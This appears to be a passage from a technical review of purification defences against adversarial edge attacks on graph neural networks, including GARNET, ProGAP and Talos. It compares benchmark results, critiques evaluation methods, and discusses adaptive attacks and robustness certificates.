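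Xue and colleagues tested ProGAP against three poisoning attacks on four citation graphs. When Metattack changed half of Cora's edges, the version trained on PubMed reached 77.3 percent, compared with 65.2 for GPR-GAE, 48.3 for GCN-Jaccard and 44.1 for GCN-SVD. The margin over a fixed rule was much smaller on PubMed, where a version of ProGAP trained on product data reached 82.0 percent and GCN-SVD reached 81.2. ProGAP came first in 22 of 28 settings by the paper's count, but that count uses the best result from three versions trained on different source graphs.

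The comparison with GPR-GAE is doubtful. GPR-GAE's accuracy on CiteSeer stayed between 64.7 and 65.6 percent with or without an attack, as if the classifier hardly used the edges. On the clean graph, it scored eight points below a plain GCN, whereas Lee and Park measured a loss of only 0.3 points. The ProGAP results also contain two pairs of entries with the same mean and spread for different graphs, which suggests copying errors.

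Xue and colleagues also report results for attacks made with full knowledge of the defence. On Cora under poisoning, ProGAP kept 72.1 percent accuracy, compared with 59.7 for a plain GCN and 56.7 for GCN-SVD. They did not include GPR-GAE in this comparison. However, they describe the attacks inconsistently. They introduce them as "targeting classical defenses" but conclude that ProGAP withstands an attacker who knows its design. If the attacks targeted only the older defences, the result doesn't show whether ProGAP can withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

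### What the defender needs to have

| Method | What it learns from | Main threat tested |
|---|---|---|
| SimP-GCN | Observed graph, features and labels | Poisoning |
| NSPGNN | Observed graph, features and labels | Poisoning |
| GOOD-AT | Clean graph and PGD edges | Evasion |
| GPR-GAE | Clean graph and random edges | Evasion |
| ProGAP | Clean source graph and PGD edges, then the observed graph | Poisoning |

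A defender who trained GOOD-AT or GPR-GAE on a poisoned graph would label the attacker's edges as genuine. Suppose Metattack changes 20 percent of Cora's edges and four fifths of the changes are additions, as on Cora-ML. About 810 of the 5,680 observed edges are then false, so about one in seven edges labelled genuine is wrong. The false edges have features in common, so these errors are not random noise that training might average out. GPR-GAE's training would do little to correct them, since its negative examples are random pairs. GOOD-AT's PGD edges may resemble the attacker's, so its detectors would be trained on similar edges with opposite labels. They might still flag some of the attacker's edges, but they would also depend on a GCN trained on the poisoned graph.

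ProGAP avoids this problem if a trustworthy source graph exists and the false edges in it resemble those in the target graph. ProGAP's prompts and classifier still learn from the poisoned graph.

GARNET's spectral rule needs no examples of clean edges, so an attacker has no such examples to corrupt, but the attack can still alter the eigenvectors the rule uses. The rule also cannot adapt when it keeps the wrong smooth patterns, as in the dating network. A trained purifier could in principle learn from a clean graph that edges in that network join opposites.

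The published accuracies of GARNET and GPR-GAE don't show which is better, because the test conditions differed. On Cora, a GCN with GARNET reached 73.9 percent after Metattack had changed 20 percent of the edges, and one with GPR-GAE reached 69.7 percent under PR-BCD at a budget of 0.25. GARNET had to build its graph and train its classifier from poisoned data, while GPR-GAE and its classifier were trained on clean data before the attack. But GPR-GAE faced an attacker who knew the defence.

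Even the budgets are defined differently. Lee and Park set theirs as a fraction of the edges of the test nodes, which are a tenth of the graph's nodes. If those nodes have average degree, a budget of 0.25 allows about 130 changes on Cora, or 2.5 percent of all edges, but the attacker can aim all of them at the scored nodes. A direct comparison would require poisoning one graph, training both purifiers on it, and then attacking each with knowledge of how it works.

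## Accuracy and cost under standard attacks

Deng and colleagues tested GARNET against established poisoning attacks on six graphs, a far broader evaluation than Wang's tests of Spade pruning. GARNET did well, but the gain depends heavily on the GNN trained on the purified graph, and two later studies found weaker protection.

### Set-up and main results

The six graphs are Cora, PubMed, Chameleon, Squirrel, ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products. For Cora and PubMed, Deng and colleagues used the largest connected component and the data split from the Pro-GNN experiments. They took the split for Chameleon and Squirrel from the GPRGNN paper and used the official splits for the two large graphs. Results on the four smaller graphs are averages over ten runs.

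Nettack changed one to five edges per target node, and Metattack changed 10 or 20 percent of all edges. On the large graphs, Deng and colleagues used GR-BCD to change 25 or 50 percent of edges, because PR-BCD ran out of GPU memory. They chose GARNET's settings at the mildest level of each attack and kept them for the stronger levels. Truncated SVD used the same 50 components as GARNET. They ran Pro-GNN with its published settings because its accuracy was very sensitive to them.

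The table gives accuracy in percent on the clean graph and under the strongest attack of each kind. The fourth column shows the rival defence that did best under attack. Nettack results cover only the target nodes, while results for the other attacks cover the whole test set, so clean accuracies differ between attacks. GNNGuard is a GNN that reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes.

| Graph and attack | Backbone | No defence | Best rival defence | GARNET |
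|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Nettack | GCN | 81.0 / 55.7 | Pro-GNN: 80.5 / 65.4 | 81.1 / 67.0 |
| Cora, Nettack | GPRGNN | 83.0 / 62.9 | Pro-GNN: 82.0 / 63.7 | 82.8 / 71.5 |
| Cora, Metattack | GCN | 81.4 / 56.3 | Pro-GNN: 78.6 / 72.3 | 79.6 / 73.9 |
| Cora, Metattack | GPRGNN | 83.1 / 74.3 | SVD: 81.6 / 78.5 | 82.7 / 81.3 |
| PubMed, Nettack | GCN | 87.3 / 66.7 | SVD: 87.0 / 79.6 | 88.0 / 86.1 |
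| PubMed, Nettack | GPRGNN | 90.1 / 77.0 | out of memory | 91.0 / 89.5 |
| PubMed, Metattack | GCN | 87.2 / 77.2 | SVD: 84.5 / 84.3 | 85.4 / 85.1 |
| PubMed, Metattack | GPRGNN | 87.4 / 84.2 | out of memory | 86.9 / 85.7 |
| Chameleon, Nettack | GPRGNN | 71.5 / 66.3 | GNNGuard: 64.9 / 62.2 | 72.9 / 71.8 |
| Chameleon, Metattack | GPRGNN | 61.4 / 53.2 | GNNGuard: 58.0 / 49.9 | 61.1 / 60.0 |
| Squirrel, Nettack | GPRGNN | 41.4 / 39.5 | GNNGuard: 34.2 / 33.4 | 44.9 / 43.6 |
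| Squirrel, Metattack | GPRGNN | 39.5 / 35.2 | GNNGuard: 37.5 / 32.7 | 43.4 / 42.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv, GR-BCD | GCN | 70.7 / 39.1 | GNNGuard: 68.8 / 41.2 | 69.9 / 60.9 |
| ogbn-products, GR-BCD | GCN | 75.7 / 62.7 | GNNGuard: 74.8 / 63.2 | 76.1 / 75.0 |

GARNET has the highest accuracy under attack in every row and loses at most 1.8 points on clean data, but its largest gains are partly due to the weakness of the GCN. On Cora under Metattack, GARNET raises a GCN's accuracy by almost 18 points, to 73.9 percent, yet GPRGNN reaches 74.3 percent with no defence. Adding GARNET to GPRGNN gains another 7 points. On PubMed under the same attack, GARNET adds 8 points to a GCN and 1.5 to GPRGNN. A defender with a weak model might do as well by changing the model as by purifying the graph, although doing both worked best in these tests.

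GARNET's lead over Pro-GNN on Cora is small and does not hold at every attack budget. With a GCN, Pro-GNN was ahead by 1.9 points when Nettack changed one edge per target, and by about 0.1 when Nettack changed two edges or Metattack changed 10 percent of all edges. GARNET led by 1.6 to 2.3 points at the higher budgets. The standard deviations are mostly between one and two points, and they reflect only the randomness of training if the ten runs share a single split and a single attacked graph.

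On PubMed, Pro-GNN may be more accurate than GARNET. *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reprints Pro-GNN's original result of 87.1 percent after Metattack had changed 20 percent of the edges. GARNET reached 85.1 percent with a GCN, but Deng and colleagues measured only 83.9 percent for Pro-GNN. The undefended GCN scored almost the same in both papers, 77.4 and 77.2 percent, so the attacks were probably of similar strength. One likely reason Pro-GNN's scores differ is that Deng and colleagues replaced its full SVD with a truncated one on this graph, because ten runs of the original would have taken an estimated 30 days. New experiments in the 2023 paper gave 86.2 percent for GraphCON, a GNN with no purification step.

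A model that ignores the edges sets a useful minimum standard for a defence, because edge attacks cannot affect it. In the Pro-GNN experiments, such a model scored 62.1 percent on Cora. Under Metattack, the undefended GCN scores below that, and truncated SVD scores about the same, at 62.4 percent. GARNET scores almost 12 points higher than the edge-free model, so its graph still carries useful information after the attack.

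GARNET's lead over rival defences is widest on ogbn-arxiv, at almost 20 points. Doubling the attack there from 25 to 50 percent of the edges lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 6 points for the undefended GCN. But the attack on ogbn-products looks weak for its size. Geisler and colleagues pushed accuracy on that graph below 60 percent by changing only about 2 percent of the edges, while here a GCN was still 62.7 percent accurate after an attack 25 times as large. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Geisler and colleagues used PR-BCD for an evasion attack, and retraining on the altered graph may have helped the GCN here to adapt. Still, GARNET's 75 percent accuracy on ogbn-products is not evidence that it would stay that accurate under the most damaging attack of the same size.

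### Chameleon and Squirrel

The GARNET paper's abstract reports accuracy gains of up to 10.23 points over other defences. This figure comes from Squirrel under Nettack, where GARNET reached 43.64 percent and GNNGuard 33.41 percent. GNNGuard did worse there than the undefended GPRGNN, which GARNET beat by 4.19 points. Every other competing defence also did worse than no defence on both heterophilous graphs.

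Nettack is also a mild test on these graphs. It lowered the undefended GPRGNN's accuracy by only 1.9 points on Squirrel, where every target had at least 20 neighbours and the attack changed five edges. Ngo and colleagues found that a retrained GCN on Squirrel misclassified 3 percent of targets after a single-edge attack by Nettack, compared with 64 percent for FGA and 70 percent for PR-BCD.

The choice of backbone also affects accuracy. Deng and colleagues tested H2GCN, a GNN designed for heterophilous graphs. On Squirrel, Nettack cut its accuracy from 55.4 to 29.6 percent, and GARNET raised it to 53.3, the largest gain over an undefended model in the paper. Under Metattack, H2GCN scored 44.8 percent undefended, more than GPRGNN with GARNET, and 50.1 percent with GARNET.

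All these figures come from the versions of the two datasets that contain duplicate nodes, which GARNET tends to link to one another. Platonov and colleagues measured how much duplicates can raise a model's score. On Squirrel, a network that used only node features scored 33.9 percent. With each node's row of the adjacency matrix as additional input, it scored 65.5 percent, but this fell to 38.4 percent when the duplicates were removed. *Clarify Confused Nodes via Separated Learning* (2023) likewise warns of leakage in methods that, like GARNET, use the adjacency matrix, and replaces both datasets with their filtered versions.

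The duplicates may influence the Metattack results more than the Nettack ones. The nodes in Chameleon's group of 92 duplicates have 18 neighbours each, and those in a group of 48 in Squirrel have 15. Nettack targets need at least 20 neighbours, so neither group can supply them, but both groups count towards the whole-test-set accuracy used for Metattack. Other groups, whose nodes have more neighbours, could affect both results.

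On the filtered datasets, the edges add little accuracy for an attack to destroy. Platonov and colleagues found that GPRGNN scored 39.0 percent on filtered Squirrel and 39.9 percent on filtered Chameleon, only 2.4 and 3.2 points more than the network that uses features alone. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* reports only 34.8 and 35.6 percent for a GCN on the same graphs, but 41.0 and 44.0 percent for GREAD, another GNN. Since a defender can always ignore the edges, purification could save GPRGNN only the two or three points that the edges add, unless the rebuilt graph is better than the clean one. GARNET's reported gains of 4 to 7 points over the undefended GPRGNN under attack on the unfiltered graphs may therefore not carry over to the filtered ones.

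### Time and memory

Deng and colleagues report that GARNET with GPRGNN ran up to 14.7 times faster than earlier defences on graphs such as Cora and Squirrel, counting both purification and training. Pro-GNN was extremely slow because it decomposes the matrix again in every training epoch. Truncated SVD needs only one decomposition, but it produces a dense matrix that slows down every GNN layer.

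Both dense methods also ran out of GPU memory on PubMed, a graph of fewer than 20,000 nodes, when used with GPRGNN, though they could still run with a GCN. The largest GPU on the machine had 48 gigabytes. A single dense matrix for PubMed takes only about 1.6 gigabytes, so the failure depends on how many intermediate results the model has to store. Neither method ran on ogbn-arxiv or ogbn-products.

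GARNET's memory use grows as

$$O\big(|V|(\log|V|+k)+|E|\big),$$

which covers the search index, the kNN graph and the observed graph. The full procedure took 40 minutes on ogbn-arxiv and 4 hours on ogbn-products, compared with more than 2 and 11 hours for GNNGuard. The second graph has 14 times as many nodes and 53 times as many edges as the first, but took only six times as long. This fits the near-linear running time that Deng and colleagues derive, although two measurements that include training can't establish it.

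Training can be slower on the rebuilt graph than on the original. With $k=50$, the base graph for ogbn-arxiv has at least 4.2 million edges before pruning, while the original has 1.2 million. For ogbn-products, the minimum is 61 million edges, about the same as in the original.

Ngo and colleagues' timings do not show the same advantage over GNNGuard on small graphs. On Cora, GARNET took 2.6 seconds and GNNGuard 1.9; on PubMed, GARNET took 25.8 seconds and GNNGuard 4.4. GARNET was faster only on Squirrel, the graph with the most edges. Such timings depend heavily on the implementation. *Exploiting Global Graph Homophily for Generalized Defense in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports 47 seconds for GNNGuard on Cora, about 25 times as long as Ngo and colleagues measured.

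### Independent tests of GARNET

Two other groups have run GARNET on graphs from the original paper. One of them, Zhu, Ai and colleagues, used it as a baseline for NSPGNN and did not reproduce its near-immunity to Metattack on Chameleon and Squirrel. After the attack changed 20 percent of the edges, GARNET's accuracy fell by about 13 points on Chameleon and 10 on Squirrel, compared with 1.2 and 1.5 in the original experiments by Deng and colleagues. Its accuracy after the attack was still within five points of the original results on both graphs.

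The larger test, a benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, runs seven attacks against GARNET and other defences. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified after poisoning with one changed edge per target, averaged over the seven attacks, so lower is better. RUNG is a GNN that limits the influence of neighbours with very different features.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
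|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 43.8 | 41.6 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.0 | 26.7 | 29.0 | – | – |
| GARNET | 20.5 | 21.5 | 16.5 | 26.1 | 21.9 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 19.0 | too slow | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| GNNGuard | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

In these results, GARNET prevents about 30 to 45 percent of the misclassifications on every graph and does better than GCN-Jaccard wherever both ran. Ngo and colleagues treat GARNET's higher rate on the heterophilous graphs as an improvement, but a higher rate means that more attacks succeeded.

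GNNGuard has by far the lowest rates on the three citation graphs. Deng and colleagues did not compare GARNET with GNNGuard on Cora or PubMed, so their tables omit what may be the strongest rival there. But models that make little use of edges have an advantage on the benchmark's measure. On Chameleon, GNNGuard pruned every edge, so no edge attack could change a prediction. The rate also doesn't reflect accuracy on clean data, because every target starts out correctly classified. On clean Cora, Li, Wu and colleagues found that GNNGuard scored 76.6 percent and a plain GCN 83.1, so its robustness may come with a considerable loss of clean accuracy.

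GARNET gave much weaker protection when attackers changed five edges per target instead of one. Across the three citation graphs and both evasion and poisoning attacks, its misclassification rate rose from 18.9 to 45.2 percent, while the average for four undefended GNNs rose from 27.8 to 52.2 percent. GARNET thus made about a third fewer errors than the undefended GNNs with one edge changed, but only about a seventh fewer with five, and it fell from third to sixth among eight defences. In Deng and colleagues' experiments with a GCN, five changed edges had lowered GARNET's accuracy by only 14 points on Cora and 2 on PubMed.

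The choice of targets probably explains part of the disagreement. Ngo and colleagues' targets included the ten correctly classified nodes with the fewest neighbours, which are especially vulnerable. On Cora, three strong evasion attacks made undefended models misclassify an average of 88 percent of targets with one neighbour, but only 18 percent of those with 15. GARNET has little information about nodes with few neighbours, since a node's spectral coordinates depend on its neighbours. If a node has one true edge and five false ones, the false edges mostly determine its coordinates.

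Tuning may explain another part. Ngo and colleagues chose each defence's settings by validation accuracy on clean data, whereas Deng and colleagues had tuned GARNET on weaker versions of the same attacks. For GARNET, Ngo and colleagues' options included using 500 eigenvectors instead of 50 and adding node features to the coordinates. Both can raise clean accuracy while making the rebuilt graph easier to attack, so choosing by clean accuracy may have selected a less robust version. Ngo and colleagues also fixed the pruning threshold at 0.0003, below every value in Deng and colleagues' comparison of thresholds, although the right value depends on which version of the pruning rule the code uses.

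The benchmark's naive attack uses no gradients and no model. To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove an edge, it samples the target's neighbours and chooses one by the size of the features around it. Yet it had the second-best average rank of the seven attacks against GARNET, while the gradient-based FGA had the second-worst. Attacks that work best on an undefended GCN are therefore a poor guide to GARNET's weaknesses.

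Neither group ran GARNET on ogbn-arxiv or ogbn-products. The results on large graphs, which are the main evidence that GARNET is both robust and scalable, therefore come only from the original experiments.

### Talos, a faster purifier for small graphs

Li, Wu and colleagues also aim for a purifier that adds little to training time. Their method, Talos, deletes edges from the observed graph, as GCN-Jaccard does, but judges each edge by all the nodes it helps to connect. It starts from a measure of homophily over the whole graph,

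$$\text{Hom}=\sum_{k\ge0}\alpha^k\sum_{i,j}(A^k)_{ij}J_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}J_{ij},\qquad M=(I-\alpha A)^{-1}.$$

Here $(A^k)_{ij}$ is the number of $k$-step walks between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $J_{ij}$ is the Jaccard similarity of their features. The factor $\alpha$ gives longer walks less weight, and must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A$ for the sum to converge.

Deleting the edge between $p$ and $q$ changes Hom by $-2\alpha(M'JM)_{pq}$, where $M'$ is the matrix $M$ for the graph without that edge. This change is never positive, so Talos looks for the edges whose deletion reduces Hom the least. These are the edges whose walks mostly connect nodes with little in common. To save time, Talos replaces $M'$ with $M$, computes $MJM$ once and deletes the edges with the lowest entries, up to a chosen number.

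Suppose that, in the attacked six-node graph, nodes in the same triangle have identical features and nodes in different triangles have no features in common. The false edge a–f and the true bridge c–d then get the same score, because the graph and the features are both symmetric. If c and d share even one word and a and f share none, c–d scores higher and pruning removes a–f first.

On real graphs, the Talos measure separates attack edges from clean ones better than Jaccard similarity alone. After a PGD attack on 25 percent of the edges, Li, Wu and colleagues compared the score distributions of the two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for fully separate ones. On Cora, the statistic was 0.66 for Talos and 0.46 for Jaccard similarity. By another metric, though, about 70 percent of the attack-edge distribution still overlapped with the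 clean-edge distribution.

After Metattack changed 20 percent of Cora's edges, a GCN with Talos reached 68.2 percent accuracy, compared with 66.0 for GNNGuard, 65.9 for GCN-Jaccard and 55.2 for the plain GCN. Talos had a wider lead on Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, with 87.3 percent against 82.9 for GCN-Jaccard and 59.5 for the plain GCN. Purification took 0.04 seconds on Cora and 2.6 seconds on Computers, a larger product network.

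Talos's 68.2 percent and GARNET's 73.9 come from different papers and don't show which purifier is more accurate. The undefended GCN scored almost the same in both papers, but Pro-GNN scored 58.5 percent in the Talos experiments and 72.3 in Deng and colleagues', a difference more than twice as large as the one between Talos and GARNET. The two papers must therefore differ in their attacked graphs, their splits or the quality of their tuning.

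Talos is fast, but it does not scale as well as GARNET. Both $M$ and $J$ are dense matrices with an entry for every pair of nodes, and computing $M$ requires inverting a matrix of the same size. The largest graph in the Talos experiments was PubMed, where purification and training together took 11.6 seconds. For ogbn-arxiv, each of the two matrices would need about 115 gigabytes, so Talos in its published form has the same memory limit as truncated SVD.

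## Attacks designed with the defence in mind

Most of the attacks in the last section chose their edges to fool a GNN with no purifier, and testing a purifier only on such attacks can make it look much better than it is. Suppose the attacker adds the edge a–f to the six-node graph, and a and f have no word in common. GCN-Jaccard deletes the edge, and node a keeps its clean value of 0.96. But e and f occupy equivalent positions in the clean graph, so adding either a–e or a–f would lower a's value to 0.54 in an undefended GCN. If a and e share a single word, GCN-Jaccard keeps the edge a–e, and a's value still falls to 0.54.

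In general, let $P$ be the purifier, $f_\theta$ the GNN and $\tilde A_0$ the graph that a fixed attack produced. Then

$$\min_{\|\tilde A-A\|_0\le2\Delta}\text{acc}\big(f_\theta(P(\tilde A),X)\big)\ \le\ \text{acc}\big(f_\theta(P(\tilde A_0),X)\big).$$

The left side is the accuracy under the worst attack within the budget. Testing a fixed attack measures only the right side, which can be high even when the left side is very low. Under poisoning, the weights $\theta$ are also trained on $P(\tilde A)$, which gives the attacker a second way to lower accuracy.

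### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues were the first to measure this gap for a broad range of graph defences. They sorted 49 published defences by strategy and, before running any experiments, selected seven, usually the most cited in each category. Three were purifiers: GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD (the truncated SVD defence) and Pro-GNN. The other four, GNNGuard, RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, change the GNN or its training.

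They designed attacks for each defence and ran them on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, under evasion and poisoning, against single nodes and the whole test set. They also tuned the defences and the plain GCN for robustness without lowering clean accuracy, so that poor settings would not make a defence look weak. At each budget, they counted only the most damaging attack they found.

Each defence's score was the area under its accuracy curve. The GOOD-AT experiments used the same measure for attacks on the whole test set. Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40 percent on average, compared with attacks made for a plain GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the plain GCN against attacks on the whole test set. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, and it was smaller than their original papers had reported.

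On Cora-ML, changing 2 percent of the edges cut GCN-SVD's accuracy to below 24 percent. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about three days to develop a first working attack on GCN-SVD and half an hour to develop one on GCN-Jaccard.

The most damaging changes differed between defences. Those against GCN-SVD tended to add edges to well-connected nodes, while deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. One set of attacked graphs therefore can't test every defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their attacked graphs as a minimum test, but warn that GCN-SVD would pass part of it if the graphs made to attack GCN-SVD were left out.

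Later papers have adopted adaptive tests unevenly. Lee and Park attacked GPR-GAE with full knowledge of its design, but Xue and colleagues leave it unclear whether their attacks took ProGAP into account, and Wang chose the attack edges for the unpruned GCN. The large benchmark by Ngo and colleagues excludes attacks built to get round a defence's core mechanism, because attackers and defenders in practice don't know each other's methods. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything. Still, a defence that works only while its design is secret gives weak protection once its code is public, as GARNET's is.

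### GARNET under LowBlow

Deng and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack on GARNET is difficult to optimise because kNN construction is not differentiable. Instead, they test LowBlow, the attack by Entezari and colleagues on the leading spectral components. The table gives GPRGNN's accuracy in percent on Cora at a 20 percent budget, with Metattack for comparison.

| | Metattack | LowBlow |
|---|---|---|
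| No defence | 74.27 | 74.77 |
| Truncated SVD | 78.50 | 26.03 |
| Pro-GNN | 76.29 | 69.88 |
| GARNET | 81.34 | 77.71 |

LowBlow tests GARNET's assumption that attacks leave the leading components almost unchanged. The collapse of truncated SVD shows that this assumption fails badly under LowBlow, at least for the matrix that truncated SVD uses. GARNET nevertheless remained more accurate than the undefended model. One plausible reason is that a kNN graph depends only on which nodes are nearest, so the coordinates can shift considerably before the edges change. Deng and colleagues credit the fairly large $k$, citing *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2018), but that paper is about classifiers. Varying $k$ under LowBlow would test their explanation directly.

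LowBlow also cut GARNET's lead over the undefended model by more than half, from 7.1 points under Metattack to 2.9, although the two attacks did about equal damage to the undefended model. GARNET uses the normalised Laplacian, but LowBlow targets the spectrum of the plain adjacency matrix and was not optimised against the kNN and pruning steps. An attack that took those steps into account could do more damage.

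The budget is also hard to interpret. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that the original LowBlow produces a dense matrix with fractional entries, not a set of added and deleted edges. Deng and colleagues ran the test only on Cora because LowBlow's running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about the large graphs GARNET was designed for.

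### What a missing gradient proves

Deng and colleagues are right that the kNN step has no useful gradient. In the attacked six-node graph with $k=2$, node a's two nearest neighbours lie within 0.14 and the next nearest are 0.54 away. A small shift in the coordinates changes no edges, so the derivative is zero. A shift large enough to change which two neighbours are nearest makes an edge appear or disappear abruptly, and the derivative is undefined where that happens.

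This blocks attacks that follow the exact gradient, but it doesn't show that harmful changes are rare. The same problem had already appeared in research on image classifiers. Mujkanovic and colleagues recall that seven of nine defences in one study depended on unusable gradients, and that attackers could still break them.

Their own results show the same for graphs. Pro-GNN's training includes a term that is not differentiable, and the gradients of truncated SVD are too unstable to be much use, yet adaptive attacks succeeded against both. An adaptive attack broke GCN-Jaccard in half an hour, even though the defence makes a yes-or-no decision about deleting each edge, which Lee and Park treated as an obstacle to adaptive attacks. Against single nodes, the most effective attack in the study usually used no gradients.

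GARNET does make such a search slow, because each candidate graph needs new eigenvectors and a new kNN graph. This is a real obstacle on a graph with millions of nodes but a minor one on Cora, where Ngo and colleagues timed GARNET at 2.6 seconds.

### Direct attacks on GARNET

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) included GARNET in an adaptive evaluation of their own defence, RUNG. They ran PGD attacks on Cora-ML directly against each defended model instead of against a stand-in GCN. The table gives accuracy in percent. Attack budgets are relative to the target's degree for single targets and to the number of edges for the whole test set.

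| | Single targets: clean | 20% | 100% | 200% | Whole test set: clean | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 48.4 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.3 | 46.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 83.7 | 73.9 | 60.0 | 49.1 |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 76.5 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 51.0 |
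| GARNET | 82.4 | 70.9 | 42.7 | 9.6 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 84.6 | 78.9 | 71.8 | 65.1 |

GARNET is the most robust of the three purifiers in the table. When the attacker could change as many edges as the target had, GARNET classified 42.7 percent of targets correctly, while the GCN, GCN-Jaccard and Pro-GNN were all below 5 percent. But the features-only model classified 72.6 percent correctly at every budget. GARNET was slightly below that at the smallest budget, though within the margin of error, and well below it at larger ones.

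The advantage is much smaller for attacks on the whole test set. At a budget of 20 percent of the edges, GARNET led the GCN by 5.5 points, compared with almost 18 in Deng and colleagues' Metattack experiment on Cora. The difference does not come only from adapting the attack, because the two experiments used different versions of Cora, and Deng and colleagues tested poisoning, whereas the 5.5-point lead appears to be an evasion result. By interpolation between budgets, the GCN falls below the features-only model when the attacker changes about 15 percent of the edges, and GARNET does so at about 23 percent.

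The ranking of defences can depend heavily on the attack. GNNGuard prevented far more misclassifications than GARNET on all three citation graphs in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, but here GARNET did better at every budget. GARNET may be the stronger defence against an informed attacker, or the kNN step may have made PGD less effective against it. In either case, GARNET's figures are upper bounds on its robustness.

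RUNG's lead may also be overstated, because Hou and colleagues chose RUNG's settings for robustness but took most of the settings for competing defences from the original papers. GARNET might do better with settings chosen for these attacks.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test of GARNET would let the attacker optimise against the whole pipeline, from the observed graph through the embedding, kNN search and pruning to the GNN's predictions. Evaluators can replace any step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation during the search, but they must measure the final accuracy on the real pipeline. They should also try edges found with several different approximations and with gradient-free methods, and report the lowest accuracy at each attack budget. If all the approximations fail in the same way, high accuracy may only mean that the search was poor.

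In a poisoning test, the attacker must change the graph before the defender computes the embedding. The defender then rebuilds the graph, trains the GNN and chooses settings such as $k$ and the pruning threshold using only the attacked data. In an evasion test, the defender must recompute the embedding on the attacked graph at test time, because reusing coordinates from the clean graph would not expose the purifier to the attack. Testing Spade pruning against poisoning would also require training the first network on the poisoned graph.

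The attack budgets should range from a few edges to the point where a model that ignores the graph does better. Deng and colleagues' largest Nettack budget was five edges per target, which on Chameleon and Squirrel was at most a quarter of the target's neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues used budgets of up to twice the target's degree. The defended GNN should be compared with an undefended one tuned just as carefully, and with a features-only model to show whether the purified edges still help. The tests should cover more than one graph, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that defences ranked differently on Cora-ML and CiteSeer.

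Attacks on features need a separate test. Deng and colleagues suggest using a low-rank feature matrix for GARNET. GCN-SVD uses this matrix, but in preliminary experiments Mujkanovic and colleagues found that GCN-SVD gave no considerable gain over a plain GCN, even against feature attacks that were not adapted to it.

### Certificates

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction. It gives a lower bound on robustness, while an attack gives an upper bound. Neither GARNET nor Spade pruning has a certificate. *SPADE*'s eigenvalue bound limits how much a model can stretch distances, but it does not guarantee that any prediction will stay the same. Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defences they tested do not provide them.

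*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) presents a formal verifier for GNNs that handles changes to both edges and features. On the Amazon and Yelp datasets, it found that changing a single feature dimension could cause wrong predictions in up to 75.8 percent of cases. Applying such a verifier only to the GNN behind GARNET would cover changes to the purified graph, but it would not certify the whole pipeline. The attacker changes the observed graph, where one edge can affect many edges of the purified graph.

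Checking every case can certify the whole pipeline for the six-node graph. An attacker who may change one edge can delete one of the seven edges or add one of the eight missing ones, which gives 15 cases. With two coordinates per node, $k=2$ and a pruning cutoff of 0.4 on edge length, GARNET returns the same two triangles in all 15, and the longest edge it keeps is 0.32. No single change can therefore affect the GNN's training or its predictions, so the guarantee covers both poisoning and evasion. However, GARNET loses the true bridge c–d every time. Without the pruning cutoff, $k=3$ could break the guarantee, because the kNN step may then restore a–f.

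This method does not scale. Checking all of Cora's roughly 3.1 million possible single changes would take about three months at 2.6 seconds each, and there are nearly 5 trillion pairs of changes. Checking only the single changes at one chosen node would take less than two hours, which is practical but covers only an attacker who makes one change at that node.

A bound on how far the coordinates can move would make it unnecessary to check every case. If no node moves by more than $\delta$, and each node's distances to its $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th neighbours differ by more than $4\delta$, the neighbour lists cannot change. The Davis–Kahan bound is too loose to give a useful $\delta$, even on the six-node graph, where the exhaustive check succeeds.

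Randomised smoothing is a more general option. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee does not depend on how the model works internally, so it could cover the kNN and pruning steps. But each copy would need its own embedding and kNN graph, and the guarantee would apply to the vote, not to a single run of GARNET.
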